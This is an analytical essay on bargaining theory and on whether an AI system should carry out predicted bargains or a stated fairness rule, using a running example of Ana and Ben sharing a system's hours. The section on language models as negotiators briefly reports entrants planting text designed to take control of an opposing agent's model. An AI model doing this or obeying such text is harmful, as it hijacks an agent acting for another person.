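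Adding a third player can also eliminate the unique prediction. In Shaked's example, three people take turns proposing a division, and it passes only if the other two both accept. If the discount factor δ is at least one half, every possible division can be agreed immediately in some equilibrium, including one that gives everything to a single person. Economists can restore uniqueness by assuming that players ignore the history of the talks, so that they still think someone who has demanded 60 per cent ten times in a row is likely to ask for 50 next time. Binmore and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. Forecasting a bargain among thousands of stakeholders would therefore require knowing a great deal about what they expect of one another.

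### Quick offers and the price of impatience

The first proposer gets about five percentage points more than the other player at δ = 0.9 and half a point more at δ = 0.99. This advantage vanishes as the time between offers approaches zero. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome in this limit is a Nash solution.

Ana and Ben's figures show why. With δ = 0.9 for both, Ana would propose about (6.32, 2.84) if she went first, and Ben would propose about (5.68, 3.16). Both proposals have a product of gains of 17.95, and they lie on either side of (6, 3), where the product reaches its maximum of 18. Faster offers bring the two proposals closer together, and because their products must stay equal, they can meet only at that maximum. This happens even though each player is offering the least that the other will accept,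 not trying to maximise the product.

With unequal patience, the same reasoning applies to a weighted product. Let ρ_A and ρ_B be the rates at which Ana and Ben discount the future, so that a higher rate means less patience. The outcome approaches the point that maximises

u_A^(1/ρ_A) × u_B^(1/ρ_B).

If Ben is twice as impatient as Ana, the outcome is the weighted Nash solution with p = 2/3, which gives her gain twice the weight of his. The outcome moves from (6, 3) to (8, 2), and Ben loses two of his six hours a day. The limit is a reasonable approximation even when talks are rather slow. At δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.81, the outcome is about (8.4, 1.8) if Ana makes the first offer and (7.6, 2.2) if Ben does.

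Ben may be impatient because he has a deadline or because he is too poor to wait. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, and neither would an alignment target built on the prediction.

Fear of a breakdown can also push people to settle. Suppose that Ana and Ben don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a small chance that the talks collapse for good. The risk is the same for both, so the outcome approaches the unweighted Nash solution, measured from what each would have after the collapse. When they are also impatient, each person's weight is 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is that person's discount rate. If Ana discounts at 10 per cent a year, Ben at 20 per cent, and λ is 10 per cent a year, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. The outcome is then (7.2, 2.4) if a collapse is worth nothing to either of them.

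That outcome is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but only by coincidence. The calculation did not use anyone's largest possible gain, and a slightly different breakdown rate would have led to a different outcome. An outcome can match a normative solution without arising for the reasons that make the solution attractive.

An offer from elsewhere may not change the forecast. Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally patient and that Ben could leave for a deal worth 2 units to him. He will get 3 by staying, so Ana can ignore the alternative, and they still settle at (6, 3). If the alternative were worth 3.5, she would have to match it, and the outcome would be (5, 3.5). Economists who model wage talks often treat such an alternative as the disagreement point. With Ben's alternative worth 2, that approach would predict (4, 4), which gives him far too much unless he really would leave after the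 first refusal.

### The Nash program

Rubinstein's game gave Nash's formula a second foundation, and economists have looked for more such foundations ever since. Nash proposed this project in 1953, and it is now called the Nash program. Economists take a solution defined by axioms, write down a game whose rules capture the important features of some kind of negotiation, and check whether rational players would reach that solution.

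Nash's own game is simpler than Rubinstein's. Ana and Ben each write down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands can both be met, each person gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Every efficient division is an equilibrium of this game. For example, if Ben expects Ana to demand 8, his best demand is 2.

Nash narrowed the choice by making the players slightly unsure where the edge of the feasible set lies, so that asking for more raises the risk of getting nothing. At (8, 2), a demand 1 per cent higher would take 0.08 more hours for Ana but only 0.04 for Ben, because each unit of his needs two hours. Ben can therefore seek the same proportional gain with about half as much added risk, which gives him a stronger reason to demand more. The two incentives balance only near (6, 3). As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibria in which the players have some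 chance of agreeing converge to Nash's solution.

Hervé Moulin designed a game in 1984 that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Each player bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes an outcome. The other player can reject it and name any outcome, but if the higher bidder accepts, that outcome takes effect only with the probability in the winning bid. Suppose Ana wins with a bid of 50 per cent. Ben could reject her proposal and name his favourite outcome, so she must offer him half of his maximum of 4. That leaves her with 8, two thirds of her maximum. Winning with that bid is better than losing to it, so both players bid higher, until at 60 per cent each gets 60 per cent of their maximum whoever wins. Binmore and colleagues call this "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" and doubt that it counts as bargaining.

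A survey by the economist Serrano, written 67 years after Nash's proposal, lists dozens of such results. A model of social learning leads to the egalitarian solution if people's departures from custom depend on what they last received, and to Nash's if they don't. In an alternating-offers game studied by Fiaccadori, high costs of disagreement lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and low costs to Nash's. Herings and Predtetchinski found a plausible game whose equilibrium does not approach any known solution. Theorists can support several incompatible rules in this way, so finding a game that leads to a rule is weak evidence that people will follow the rule unless they can also be shown to be playing that game.

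An outcome also isn't fair just because such a game produces it. Binmore and colleagues write that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. If (8, 2) is the equilibrium because Ben needs a deal soon, the proof explains why his share is small but doesn't show that it is fair.

The games have another use, which Serrano calls bargaining design. Someone who has chosen a rule on normative grounds but does not know the parties' utilities could have them play a game that leads to the outcome the rule selects. The designer's reasons justify the rule, and the game only implements it. This works only if the players reason as the theory requires. *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation* (Serrano 1996) showed that games for most of the major cooperative solutions cannot rely on Nash equilibrium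 alone and need more demanding equilibrium concepts, as Rubinstein's game does.

### Why good deals fail

The players in Rubinstein's bargaining model know everything about each other and agree immediately. Real negotiators often take months, and some walk away from deals that would have benefited everyone. Most explanations of these delays and failures start from private information.

Suppose Ana owns an hour of computing time that Ben wants to buy. The hour is worth between 0 and 20 euros to each of them, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. Each knows only their own value. They should trade whenever Ben's value is higher than Ana's, but Ana has reason to exaggerate her value and Ben has reason to understate his.

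Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether a better procedure could overcome this. They relied on the revelation principle, which says that it is enough to study procedures in which each person does best by being honest if the other is honest. Whatever the original procedure, a trusted broker could ask both people for their true values, work out what each would have done in equilibrium, and carry out the result. If Ana could gain by lying to the broker, she could also have gained by acting on the same lie in the original procedure, so her original behavior would not have been part of an equilibrium.

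Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller whose values are independent and spread over overlapping ranges. No procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Each person does best by reporting honestly, if the other does.
- Each person, knowing their own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The sale takes place whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

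This is because Ben will admit to a high value only if doing so doesn't raise the price he pays, and Ana will admit to a low one only if doing so doesn't reduce what she receives. One way to ensure this is to charge Ben only what the hour is worth to Ana and pay her what it is worth to him. Neither then has a reason to lie, but Ana receives more than Ben pays in every sale, and an outsider has to cover the difference. In this example, the smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile sale happen averages 3.33 euros, which is exactly the average gain from the sales themselves.

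The best that Ana and Ben can do without a subsidy is to trade only when Ben's value exceeds Ana's by at least 5 euros. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the average if Ben's price is higher than Ana's. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, Ana asks for two thirds of her value plus 5 euros, and Ben offers two thirds of his value plus 1.67 euros. If the hour is worth 8 euros to her and 12 to him, she asks for 10.33 and he offers 9.67, so they miss a deal worth 4 euros. If it were worth 14 to him, he would offer 11 and they would trade.

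About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so Ana and Ben still obtain about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Other distributions of values can lead to larger losses. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information destroys at most half of the gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

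The theorem has limits. If the hour could only be worth 1 or 4 euros to Ana and 0 or 3 to Ben, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile sale and no others. The proof also assumes that a euro is worth the same to each person whether or not they get the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) shows that without this assumption, efficient trade is often possible when people's utilities don't depend too strongly on what they privately know. Apart from such exceptions, the theorem is a serious problem for anyone who expects rational parties to be efficient, because even under the best available procedure, rational parties can miss deals that would help them both.

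Private information about patience can delay agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a dollar, and each round of delay costs Ana two cents. It costs Ben five cents if he is a weak bargainer and one cent if he is a strong one, and only he knows which he is. Rubinstein analysed this case in 1985. If Ana thinks the chance that Ben is weak is above 57 per cent, she demands the whole dollar. A weak Ben accepts at once. A strong Ben refuses, waits a round and offers her 95 cents. A weak Ben would gain nothing by doing the same, because the delay would cost him the five cents he kept. Waiting a round therefore convinces Ana that Ben is strong, and she accepts his offer.

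Rubinstein could get this single answer only by restricting what Ana may conclude from an unexpected move. Without the restriction there are many equilibria, including some in which both sides hold out for the whole dollar for many rounds. Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein argued in 1988 that such delays should disappear as offers become more frequent, if bargainers change their behaviour only when their beliefs change. Binmore and colleagues were not persuaded, and suspected that real delays owe at least as much to people's doubts about the other side's rationality.

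### Evidence from laboratories and markets

These theories are hard to test because nobody can observe a negotiator's utilities. In *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979), Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf got around this by having subjects bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Someone who obtained 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize fixed in advance for that person, and otherwise won nothing. Because each subject had only two possible outcomes, the share of tickets measured von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whatever the person's attitude to risk. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are then both an equal split of the tickets, even if the prizes differ, because a bigger prize only changes the scale of that person's utility.

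Subjects who knew only their own prize settled close to an equal split of the tickets. When one prize was three times the other and both people knew it, agreements shifted towards giving more tickets to the person with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings closer together. The feasible set and the disagreement point had not changed, so the subjects were responding to the difference in prizes, which an arbitrator must ignore under scale invariance.

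Roth and Keith Murnighan explored this in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), with prizes of 20 and 5 dollars. They varied which bargainers knew both prizes and whether each knew what the other knew. When the person with the 5-dollar prize did not know about the larger one, most pairs who agreed split the tickets equally. When that person did know, the agreements clustered around an equal split and an 80–20 split that gave both people the same expected winnings. Because of this clustering, and because some pairs failed to agree at all, an average of these results would describe almost none of the negotiations.

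Tests of alternating offers have also contradicted the simple theory. In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989), Jack Ochs and Roth had subjects take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank after each refusal. When people turned down an offer, about four out of five then asked for less money than they had just refused. That makes no sense if they want only money, but it does if they also mind being treated unfairly. A forecaster has to allow for people's judgments of fairness, whether or not they are sound.

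More recent experiments impose less structure. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (2019), Camerer, Nave and Smith gave pairs ten seconds to agree on a payment by moving markers on a screen. Only one of the two knew how much money there was to share. Pairs failed to agree more often when there was less to share, as theory predicted, and they usually split small sums equally. A statistical model forecast disagreements better when it used early marker movements as well as the sum at stake, but such data don't exist for bargaining that never takes place.

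Laboratory subjects play for small sums and often have no experience of the task. Bradley Larsen studied professionals in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021), using records of more than 250,000 attempts to sell used cars at wholesale auctions. If the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price, the auction house carries offers back and forth between the seller and the highest bidder. Larsen estimated what the cars were worth to each side and compared the gains from trade with the maximum possible under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Some pairs failed to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Overall, the dealers still obtained most of the gains achievable when each side's valuation is private.

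In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020), Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Larsen and Steven Tadelis examined over 25 million listings from eBay's Best Offer service, where a buyer can propose a price below the one advertised and the seller can reply with another. About a third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement, as they would in Rubinstein's game. Most of the rest ended in a later agreement or in none. People with better alternatives got better prices, as the theory predicts. But they also made gradual concessions in return for the other side's, and they liked to propose and accept the midpoint between the last two offers. Standard models do not account for either habit, and the paper attributes both to social norms.

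### Predicting a range of outcomes

Given this variety, Wolpert and Bono (2013) argue in *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution* that predicting a single outcome is a mistake. They turn some of Nash's axioms into conditions on probabilities. For example, the relative likelihood of two outcomes should not change when everyone's utilities are rescaled or when some third outcome is removed. These conditions express the ignorance of a forecaster who knows only the feasible set, and so has no basis for expecting such changes to matter. They are not meant as facts about bargainers. Wolpert and Bono also require that every outcome that makes all parties better off than disagreement have some chance of occurring, but they do not require Pareto efficiency.

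The conditions imply that the probability of an outcome is proportional to a product of powers of the gains. For Ana and Ben this is

u_A^a × u_B^b,

where a and b reflect their bargaining power. If the two powers are equal and positive, the most likely outcome is Nash's solution, (6, 3). This gives the Nash solution a more modest part in forecasting, as the peak of a spread of results instead of the result itself.

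The peak can be a poor summary of the distribution. If a and b are both 1, the average outcome for Ana and Ben is about (5.2, 2.1), which uses only nine and a half of the twelve hours. Predicting the average minimizes the expected squared error, while predicting the peak gives the best chance of being exactly right. More generally, Wolpert and Bono point out that the best single forecast depends on how bad each kind of error would be. An AI system told to carry out "the predicted bargain" would still need instructions about which feature of the distribution to use, and using the average would leave it idle for part of the day.

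The main example is the rerouting of aircraft around bad weather, which airlines and controllers negotiate without a fixed procedure. Several routes can give the parties the same utilities, so the most likely route may not produce the most likely pair of utilities. A regulator who knows the distribution can also try to improve it, for instance by suggesting a non-binding route that might draw the parties towards it. However, the probabilities come from the axioms and from assumed bargaining powers, and the flight negotiations are simulated. The experiments support predicting a distribution much more strongly than they support this particular formula.

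### Language models as negotiators

People have begun to let AI systems negotiate for them, and these systems can also influence the outcome. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested language models acting for both buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Different models got significantly different results for the people they represented, and some overspent a buyer's budget or accepted unreasonable deals. The models tested have since been superseded, so these particular failures may no longer occur. The imbalance in results is more likely to remain, since it arises whenever one party can use a better negotiator than the other.

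Bargaining outcomes also depend on the instructions agents are given. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between the entries. Warm agents did better on the main measures of success, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share. Some entrants used tactics with no close human equivalent, such as planting text designed to take control of the other side's model. If Ana writes better instructions than Ben, she may get more hours from the shared system even though their needs haven't changed.

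A model that accurately predicts human bargains will also reproduce their inefficiency. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* studies models that output a pair of utilities instead of holding a conversation. On a well-known dataset of human negotiations over camping supplies, standard generative models scored near zero on a measure of closeness to Nash's solution, because they had learned to imitate people who fix on opening offers and settle too early. Steering the model towards the solution raised the score to 54 per cent on that dataset and 89 per cent on another, compared with 99 per cent on artificial problems.

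More advanced systems might bargain in ways that neither human data nor equilibrium theory can forecast. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents that can bind themselves in advance to procedures that depend on each other's procedures. One might commit to demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. The agents can also hand their decisions to a successor, or refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If both lock in incompatible demands, bargaining fails and each falls back on its alternative, which may be open conflict. DiGiovanni deliberately does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they will reach an equilibrium. The model is qualitative and has no data behind it, but if DiGiovanni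 is right not to assume equilibrium, the uniqueness proofs that made Rubinstein's game so useful for prediction would not apply to such agents.

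## The case for a specified solution over a predicted outcome

If an AI system carries out the bargain that Ana and Ben would probably strike, its builders seem to avoid a moral choice. They forecast what the two owners would do and leave the values to them. The case for a stated rule denies that the builders have avoided the choice, and adds that a forecast is a poor standard to act on. It has five premises:

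1. "What they would agree to" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the procedure, the information and the parties' patience.
2. Those features have no claim to decide who gets what.
3. Real bargaining wastes gains that a rule can secure.
4. A system that carries out predicted bargains rewards people for gathering power beforehand.
5. People can inspect, contest and test an explicit rule.

The conclusion is that the system should apply a stated rule instead of the predicted bargain. The argument as presented here is reconstructed from the work of writers who disagree with one another. Ken Binmore, the clearest source for the opening premise, thinks Nash's solution has no merit as a standard of fairness. Someone who rejects one premise can still find the others sufficient for the conclusion.

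### Premise 1: the prediction depends on a procedure

The philosopher David Gauthier, whose book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, asked whether bargaining has rational principles that hold in every context, as maximising expected utility does for individual choice. In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) thinks it does not: "Without the context of a negotiation procedure, the bargaining problem is indeterminate." Nash's demand game leads Ana and Ben to (6, 3) and Moulin's auction leads them to (7.2, 2.4), so a forecaster has to know which game they are playing.

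One could object, on Binmore's own grounds, that some procedures are more natural than others. He prefers models with as few unexplained restrictions as possible. Moulin's game needs a referee to run its lottery, and Binmore asks who hired the referee and what makes the players obey. If Ana could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she would keep almost everything, but nothing explains why Ben can't make a counteroffer. If both can make offers as fast as they like, they are playing Rubinstein's game with very short intervals between offers. That game needs no referee, and neither player has an obvious reason to break its rules. A forecaster could use it as the default and predict a weighted Nash solution.

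Even this default depends on how delay affects the players and what they know about each other. Equal discount rates lead to (6, 3). But if each player loses a fixed amount of utility per day of delay, Binmore shows, the same game leads to a utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the players' utilities after dividing each by that player's daily loss. If Ana and Ben each lose one unit a day, Ana gets all twelve hours, but if Ben loses only a third of a unit, he gets his full eight. Binmore's models also assume that the players know each other's tastes and beliefs, and he thought in 1988 that bargaining without such knowledge still lacked a solid theory.

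The builders could instead specify the procedure Ana and Ben would actually use and how patient they actually are. That is probably definite enough for two co-owners who negotiate every month. But millions of users who will never negotiate with each other have no real procedure to copy, and if they did meet, they might begin by bargaining over the procedure. The premise is therefore much stronger for an AI system with a global public than for a household robot.

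### Premise 2: bargaining strength is not a claim

John Rawls says that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He names political power, wealth and native endowments, and denies that dividing things according to "threat advantage" is a basis for political justice. Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a society's main institutions, not every private contract, and few people object when a car dealer gets a good price by being patient. An AI system that acts for whole nations is closer to Rawls's subject than a car sale is.

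However, bargaining strength sometimes reflects something that deserves credit. Ana may be able to wait because she saved, or she may have good alternatives because she learned a trade. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they own, and they keep whatever they acquired without making others worse off. In his view, ignoring their strength would take away something that belongs to them.

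But under a forecast, Ana benefits from her patience whatever its source. She would do just as well if she had inherited her savings or taken them from Ben. If her contribution matters, a rule can include it directly. If Ana paid two thirds of the price, weighting Nash's product accordingly gives (8, 2), which is also the forecast if Ben is twice as impatient as she is. If it then emerged that Ben had paid half, the rule-based system would change this division, while the predictive system would change it only if the news affected how the two of them bargain.

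Rawls's complaint also applies to specified bargaining rules. Nash's solution measures gains from the disagreement point, so if Ana can make disagreement terrible for Ben, the rule gives her a larger share. Rawls's argument therefore supports a rule only if its builders can justify the disagreement point they use.

Binmore calls ethical readings of Nash's solution the "most invidious" of the common misinterpretations, because he thinks ethical decisions require comparing people's utilities, which Nash's axioms exclude. He compares asking whether one likes the solution to asking whether one likes 2 + 2 = 4, since in his view the only question is whether it is accurate. If he is right, builders who want a fair rule should look to the egalitarian or utilitarian solution instead. But his view also implies that an accurate forecast carries no moral authority, which is the premise of this argument.

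He also rejects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because individual monotonicity fails in Nash's and Rubinstein's models. That failure is a reason to doubt the axiom as a prediction of bargaining outcomes, but not as a standard for judging them.

### Premise 3: a rule can secure gains that bargainers lose

Real negotiators often waste gains, and a model that imitates them copies this and other faults. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* cites earlier work in which AI agents trained on historical bargaining records reproduced demographic disparities in the results. The paper's own system, which steers towards Nash's solution, left no party worse off in any of its tests than it would have been without an agreement.

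Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every procedure, including one in which an AI system asks Ana and Ben what an hour is worth to them and then applies a rule. They have the same reasons to exaggerate to the system as to each other. Choosing a fairer or more efficient rule would not recover the gains that even the best possible procedure loses.

A rule can still prevent losses that don't come from private information, such as losses from stubbornness, fatigue, or anchoring on opening offers. It can prevent the rest only if the system learns people's utilities in a way they can't manipulate, or if someone pays a subsidy or makes participation compulsory. The premise is true of a well-informed system, but how far it holds for one that depends on self-reports is an empirical question.

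A defender of prediction could also propose to forecast the bargain and then allocate any time it leaves unused. The average outcome in Wolpert and Bono's model was about (5.2, 2.1), which leaves the system idle for 2.6 hours a day. Giving all of that time to Ana produces (7.8, 2.1), and giving it all to Ben produces (5.2, 3.4). These outcomes and every division in between are efficient. Choosing among them is another bargaining problem, with the forecast as its disagreement point. Nash's solution would split the idle time equally and arrive at (6.5, 2.75). So this approach also needs a rule for choosing among efficient outcomes, and its defender would have to justify that rule.

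### Premise 4: prediction rewards gathering power

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally patient and learn a year in advance that a system will carry out their predicted bargain. Ana can improve her predicted share by building up reserves that let her wait longer. If she halves her discount rate, the prediction moves from (6, 3) to (8, 2), so she would give up almost two hours a day to do it. Ben has the same reason to build reserves. If both succeed, the prediction returns to (6, 3) and neither gains anything from the money they spent.

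This premise is mostly reconstructed. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining comes close to it, since the agents can "prepare" before they negotiate, for instance by thinking more or developing capabilities. Gauthier had a related worry that people would profit in bargaining from earlier predation, so he did not let his bargainers start from whatever they could seize.

Specified rules give some of the same incentive, which weakens the argument somewhat. Ana can improve her position under Nash's solution by raising her fallback or lowering Ben's. She can also lobby over which rule the builders adopt and who counts as a party. But a rule removes the reward for patience, nerve, skilled negotiators and a reputation for stubbornness, because none of these appears in the feasible set or the disagreement point.

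The builders could keep the forecast but fix its date, so that the system carries out what people would have agreed to on 1 January of some past year. Later efforts to gain power would then make no difference, which would end the race, provided nobody anticipated the date. But fixing the date would make permanent whatever advantages people happened to have that day, which is what Rawls objected to. The builders would also have to choose the date, which is a normative decision that can't be made by forecasting.

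### Premise 5: people can examine a rule

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an "AI Decider", a general-purpose system that makes morally significant decisions for people who disagree. It could combine their judgments by some fair method, or it could predict what such a method would produce. Robinson notes that one might object to the predictive version because its decisions would not rest on the right reasons. She also describes a system that searches for decisions and rationalisations that it predicts people will accept, and she thinks many would rightly be uneasy about being subject to it. Her topic is moral disagreement, whereas Ana and Ben only want different things, but the same worry applies. Ben could object to a rule that gives him six hours, but if the system tells him that he would have given in, he can dispute little except its assessment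 of his character.

An outsider can test whether a system follows a rule without knowing how the system works inside, because she can work out the right result of each test in advance. To test for Nash's solution, she can swap the two owners' utilities and check that their gains swap too. She can also double Ben's utilities and check that the division of the day stays the same, or delete an outcome that the system did not choose and check that its choice stays the same.

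Forecasts are more testable than specified solutions, but only where the predicted bargaining takes place. A model can then build up a record of accuracy, whereas no observation can show that equal gains are unfair. But a system that carries out the predicted bargain usually makes the negotiation unnecessary, so nobody finds out what the parties would have done. Even a perfect record would show only that the forecasts are accurate, not that the predicted outcomes are fair.

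A simple formula may also hide a complicated system, because the utilities in Nash's product may come from a learned model that nobody understands. Stating the rule doesn't solve that problem, but it helps people locate mistakes. Ben can argue that the system has misjudged his need for computing time, or he can accept its estimate and argue that the product of gains is the wrong standard.

Predictability is a weaker reason to prefer a specified solution. Robinson cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that a legal system should give citizens a predictable environment in which to plan their lives. She replies that any method of combining people's views will give different results for different groups, and that the overall gain in predictability is unclear. Bargaining rules have the same problem, since their results change with the parties' utilities and opportunities.

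### Whether the stronger party would accept the rule

Suppose Ana expects to get 8 by bargaining with Ben, who is in a hurry, but Nash's solution gives her 6. Why should she agree to it, or keep to it once she has agreed? Gauthier and Binmore both try to derive morality from the interests of rational individuals, but they disagree about the answer.

Under Gauthier's rule, each party begins by claiming the most they could get. Their relative concession is the fraction of that claim, measured from the starting point, that they give up. The fair outcome minimizes the largest relative concession, which for two parties gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. At (7.2, 2.4), Ana and Ben each concede 40 per cent. Gauthier argued that no rational person can expect another to make a concession that she would not make herself. He also thought that rational people would keep such an agreement even when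 they could gain by breaking it.

Binmore rejects both steps. He observes that Gauthier's defence uses "concession" in two senses, as an algebraic ratio and as something people do, and that equal rationality does not obviously require equal ratios. He also denies that people can bind themselves without a way to enforce the commitment. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, cites experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After playing for money about ten times, nearly all subjects cheat. Agreements therefore have to be self-policing, meaning that each party wants to keep them as long as the others do.

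This requirement also affects how people carry out an agreement. Binmore describes a firm whose workers and managers gradually give up old privileges in exchange for a better arrangement. Either side can stop halfway and demand new talks that start from their current position. He shows that with Nash's solution, the original deal survives only if both sides' gains grow in a fixed proportion throughout. Ana and Ben could introduce their system in stages. If each of them first gets two hours a day, they stand at (2, 1), and bargaining over the other eight hours still leads to (6, 3). If Ana's first four hours come before any of Ben's, they stand at (4, 0), and new talks lead to (8, 2). A fair rule could fail because of the order in which the builders phased in the system.

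Self-policing is a weaker requirement when people deal with each other repeatedly, because they can punish cheating later. Binmore's 2006 paper uses a 1950s result called the folk theorem. Under this theorem, any feasible outcome that both players prefer to the status quo can be self-policing if they care enough about the future. For Ana and Ben, that includes (8, 2), (6, 3) and (7.2, 2.4). Stability therefore rules out far fewer outcomes than the objection implies, and it does not favour the predicted bargain. Binmore believes that fairness norms evolved to help people settle on one of these many stable outcomes.

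Researchers disagree about which norm is most stable. Binmore argues that people follow a utilitarian norm when an outside authority enforces agreements and an egalitarian one when nobody does. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, studied how such norms spread and found that the utilitarian solution has stability properties that other arrangements lack. An AI system that reliably carries out a rule would itself be a kind of outside enforcer, which on Binmore's account weakens the case for the egalitarian solution, although the system could not enforce anything against a party able to switch it off.

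Binmore's egalitarian norm weights each person's gains by a social judgment of their worth. He also expects these judgments to drift over time until the norm picks the same outcome as Nash's solution. Ana and Ben's society would come to treat two of her units as equal to one of his and call (6, 3) an equal division. If Nash's solution reflects bargaining power, a survey of what people consider fair would partly measure power too, which should worry anyone who plans to calibrate a rule on present ideas of fairness. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, describes Binmore's position as "cautious egalitarianism".

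Bargaining is also worth less than 8 to Ana, because the talks may fail. If failure leaves her with nothing, she should refuse the rule only if she thinks the chance of success is above 75 per cent. Some parties will have good reason to be that confident, and arguments about fairness will not give them a selfish motive to accept less, so a rule that needs their cooperation has to offer them enough to get it.

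### Consent

Real agreement has a value that formulas lack. If Ana and Ben talk it over and settle on (8, 2), both have authorised the result, and Ben can't complain that someone imposed it on him. Consent also has practical benefits. Robinson cites Awad and colleagues, who warn in their research on self-driving cars that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected their solutions and stayed out of the cars. She adds that none of the compromise methods she considers can guarantee everyone's acceptance.

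This is a serious objection to imposing a rule, but it doesn't favour prediction. Predicting that Ben would agree to a bargain doesn't mean he has agreed to it. He might reasonably accept a poor bargain he had made himself but resent a machine that assumed he would make it. If consent is what matters, the builders should ask for it, by putting the rule to the people it will govern or by letting them negotiate.

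They could also use the rule as a default, which applies unless the parties agree on something else. With (6, 3) as the default, being short of time would no longer force Ben to accept (8, 2). Since (6, 3) is efficient, no other division benefits both parties. If they agree to move away from it, either one of them is being generous or the system's estimate of their utilities is wrong. Letting them move does little harm and may correct a mistake. The arrangement suits small groups better than large ones, because a million users can't renegotiate every decision.

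### Needs, rights and desert

Bargaining rules use only utilities, and the economist John Roemer argued in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986) that justice requires more than that. In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), a reply to Roemer, the moral philosopher Scanlon reports Roemer's conclusion as the claim that principles of justice must take into account which goods people receive, not merely how much utility the goods produce. Scanlon agrees with this claim and broadly accepts Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory.

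Roemer wrote down axioms meant to express equality of resources and proved that they lead to equality of welfare. He supports one of them with a story about Andrea and Bob, in which differences in endorphins affect how much utility people get from corn. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, equalising resources requires making up for Bob's disadvantage. Scanlon replies that the axiom goes much further than the story, because it requires the same division of goods in any two situations where the effects on utility match, even if the goods are quite different. Only someone who already thinks that utility is all that matters has a natural reason to accept it.

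Scanlon's example of religion shows a problem with equalizing welfare. Suppose one person's faith is especially burdensome or makes her feel guilty. Under a principle of equal welfare, this would count as bad luck that entitles her to compensation. But she holds the faith because she thinks it true, and relieving its burdens might destroy their point. Scanlon would give everyone a fair chance to practise their religion, without adjusting for the utility that results. He justifies a list of such resources by appealing to interests people share, such as food, shelter and education.

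Ana and Ben's inequalities have the same gap, since they leave out what Ben's hours are for. Prediction has an advantage here because real co-owners, like Roth and Malouf's subjects, respond to facts that formal rules ignore. They might well make allowance for a medical emergency, and a forecast of their agreement would include that allowance. But the forecast would also reflect Ben's fear of arguments and Ana's larger savings, and the predicted division alone does not show how much each factor contributed.

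A rule can include such claims openly. Builders can remove every outcome that violates rights before computing a solution, weight a party's gains for desert or need, or adjust the disagreement point for prior ownership. But these additions come from moral argument, and the axioms no longer single out an answer. Roemer accepted this. In a later book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, he writes that philosophers must "move beyond the 'single characterizations' of social choice and axiomatic bargaining theory". His objection defeats the idea that Nash's four axioms, or any similar list, could settle what an AI system should do, but it leaves room for a rule that combines a formula with stated rights and weights.

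### Those who cannot bargain

Animals, infants and people not yet born can't make or refuse offers, so a bargain between Ana and Ben takes them into account only as far as Ana or Ben cares about them. Ana's hens affect the outcome if she would give up an hour of the system's time to improve their conditions, but if neither she nor Ben cares about them, they have no influence, however badly they fare. Gauthier's theory has the same result, because it grounds morality in the benefits of cooperation and hens have nothing to offer in return.

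Prediction can't repair this, since there is no fact about what a hen would accept. The builders of a specified rule can, at least in principle, repair it by adding the hens as a party, with a guardian or a scientific model supplying their utilities. They then have to decide how many parties to add, which can greatly change the solution. For example, adding one future owner who wants exactly what Ben wants moves Nash's solution from (6, 3) to (4, 4). Nobody knows how many future people there will be or what they will want.

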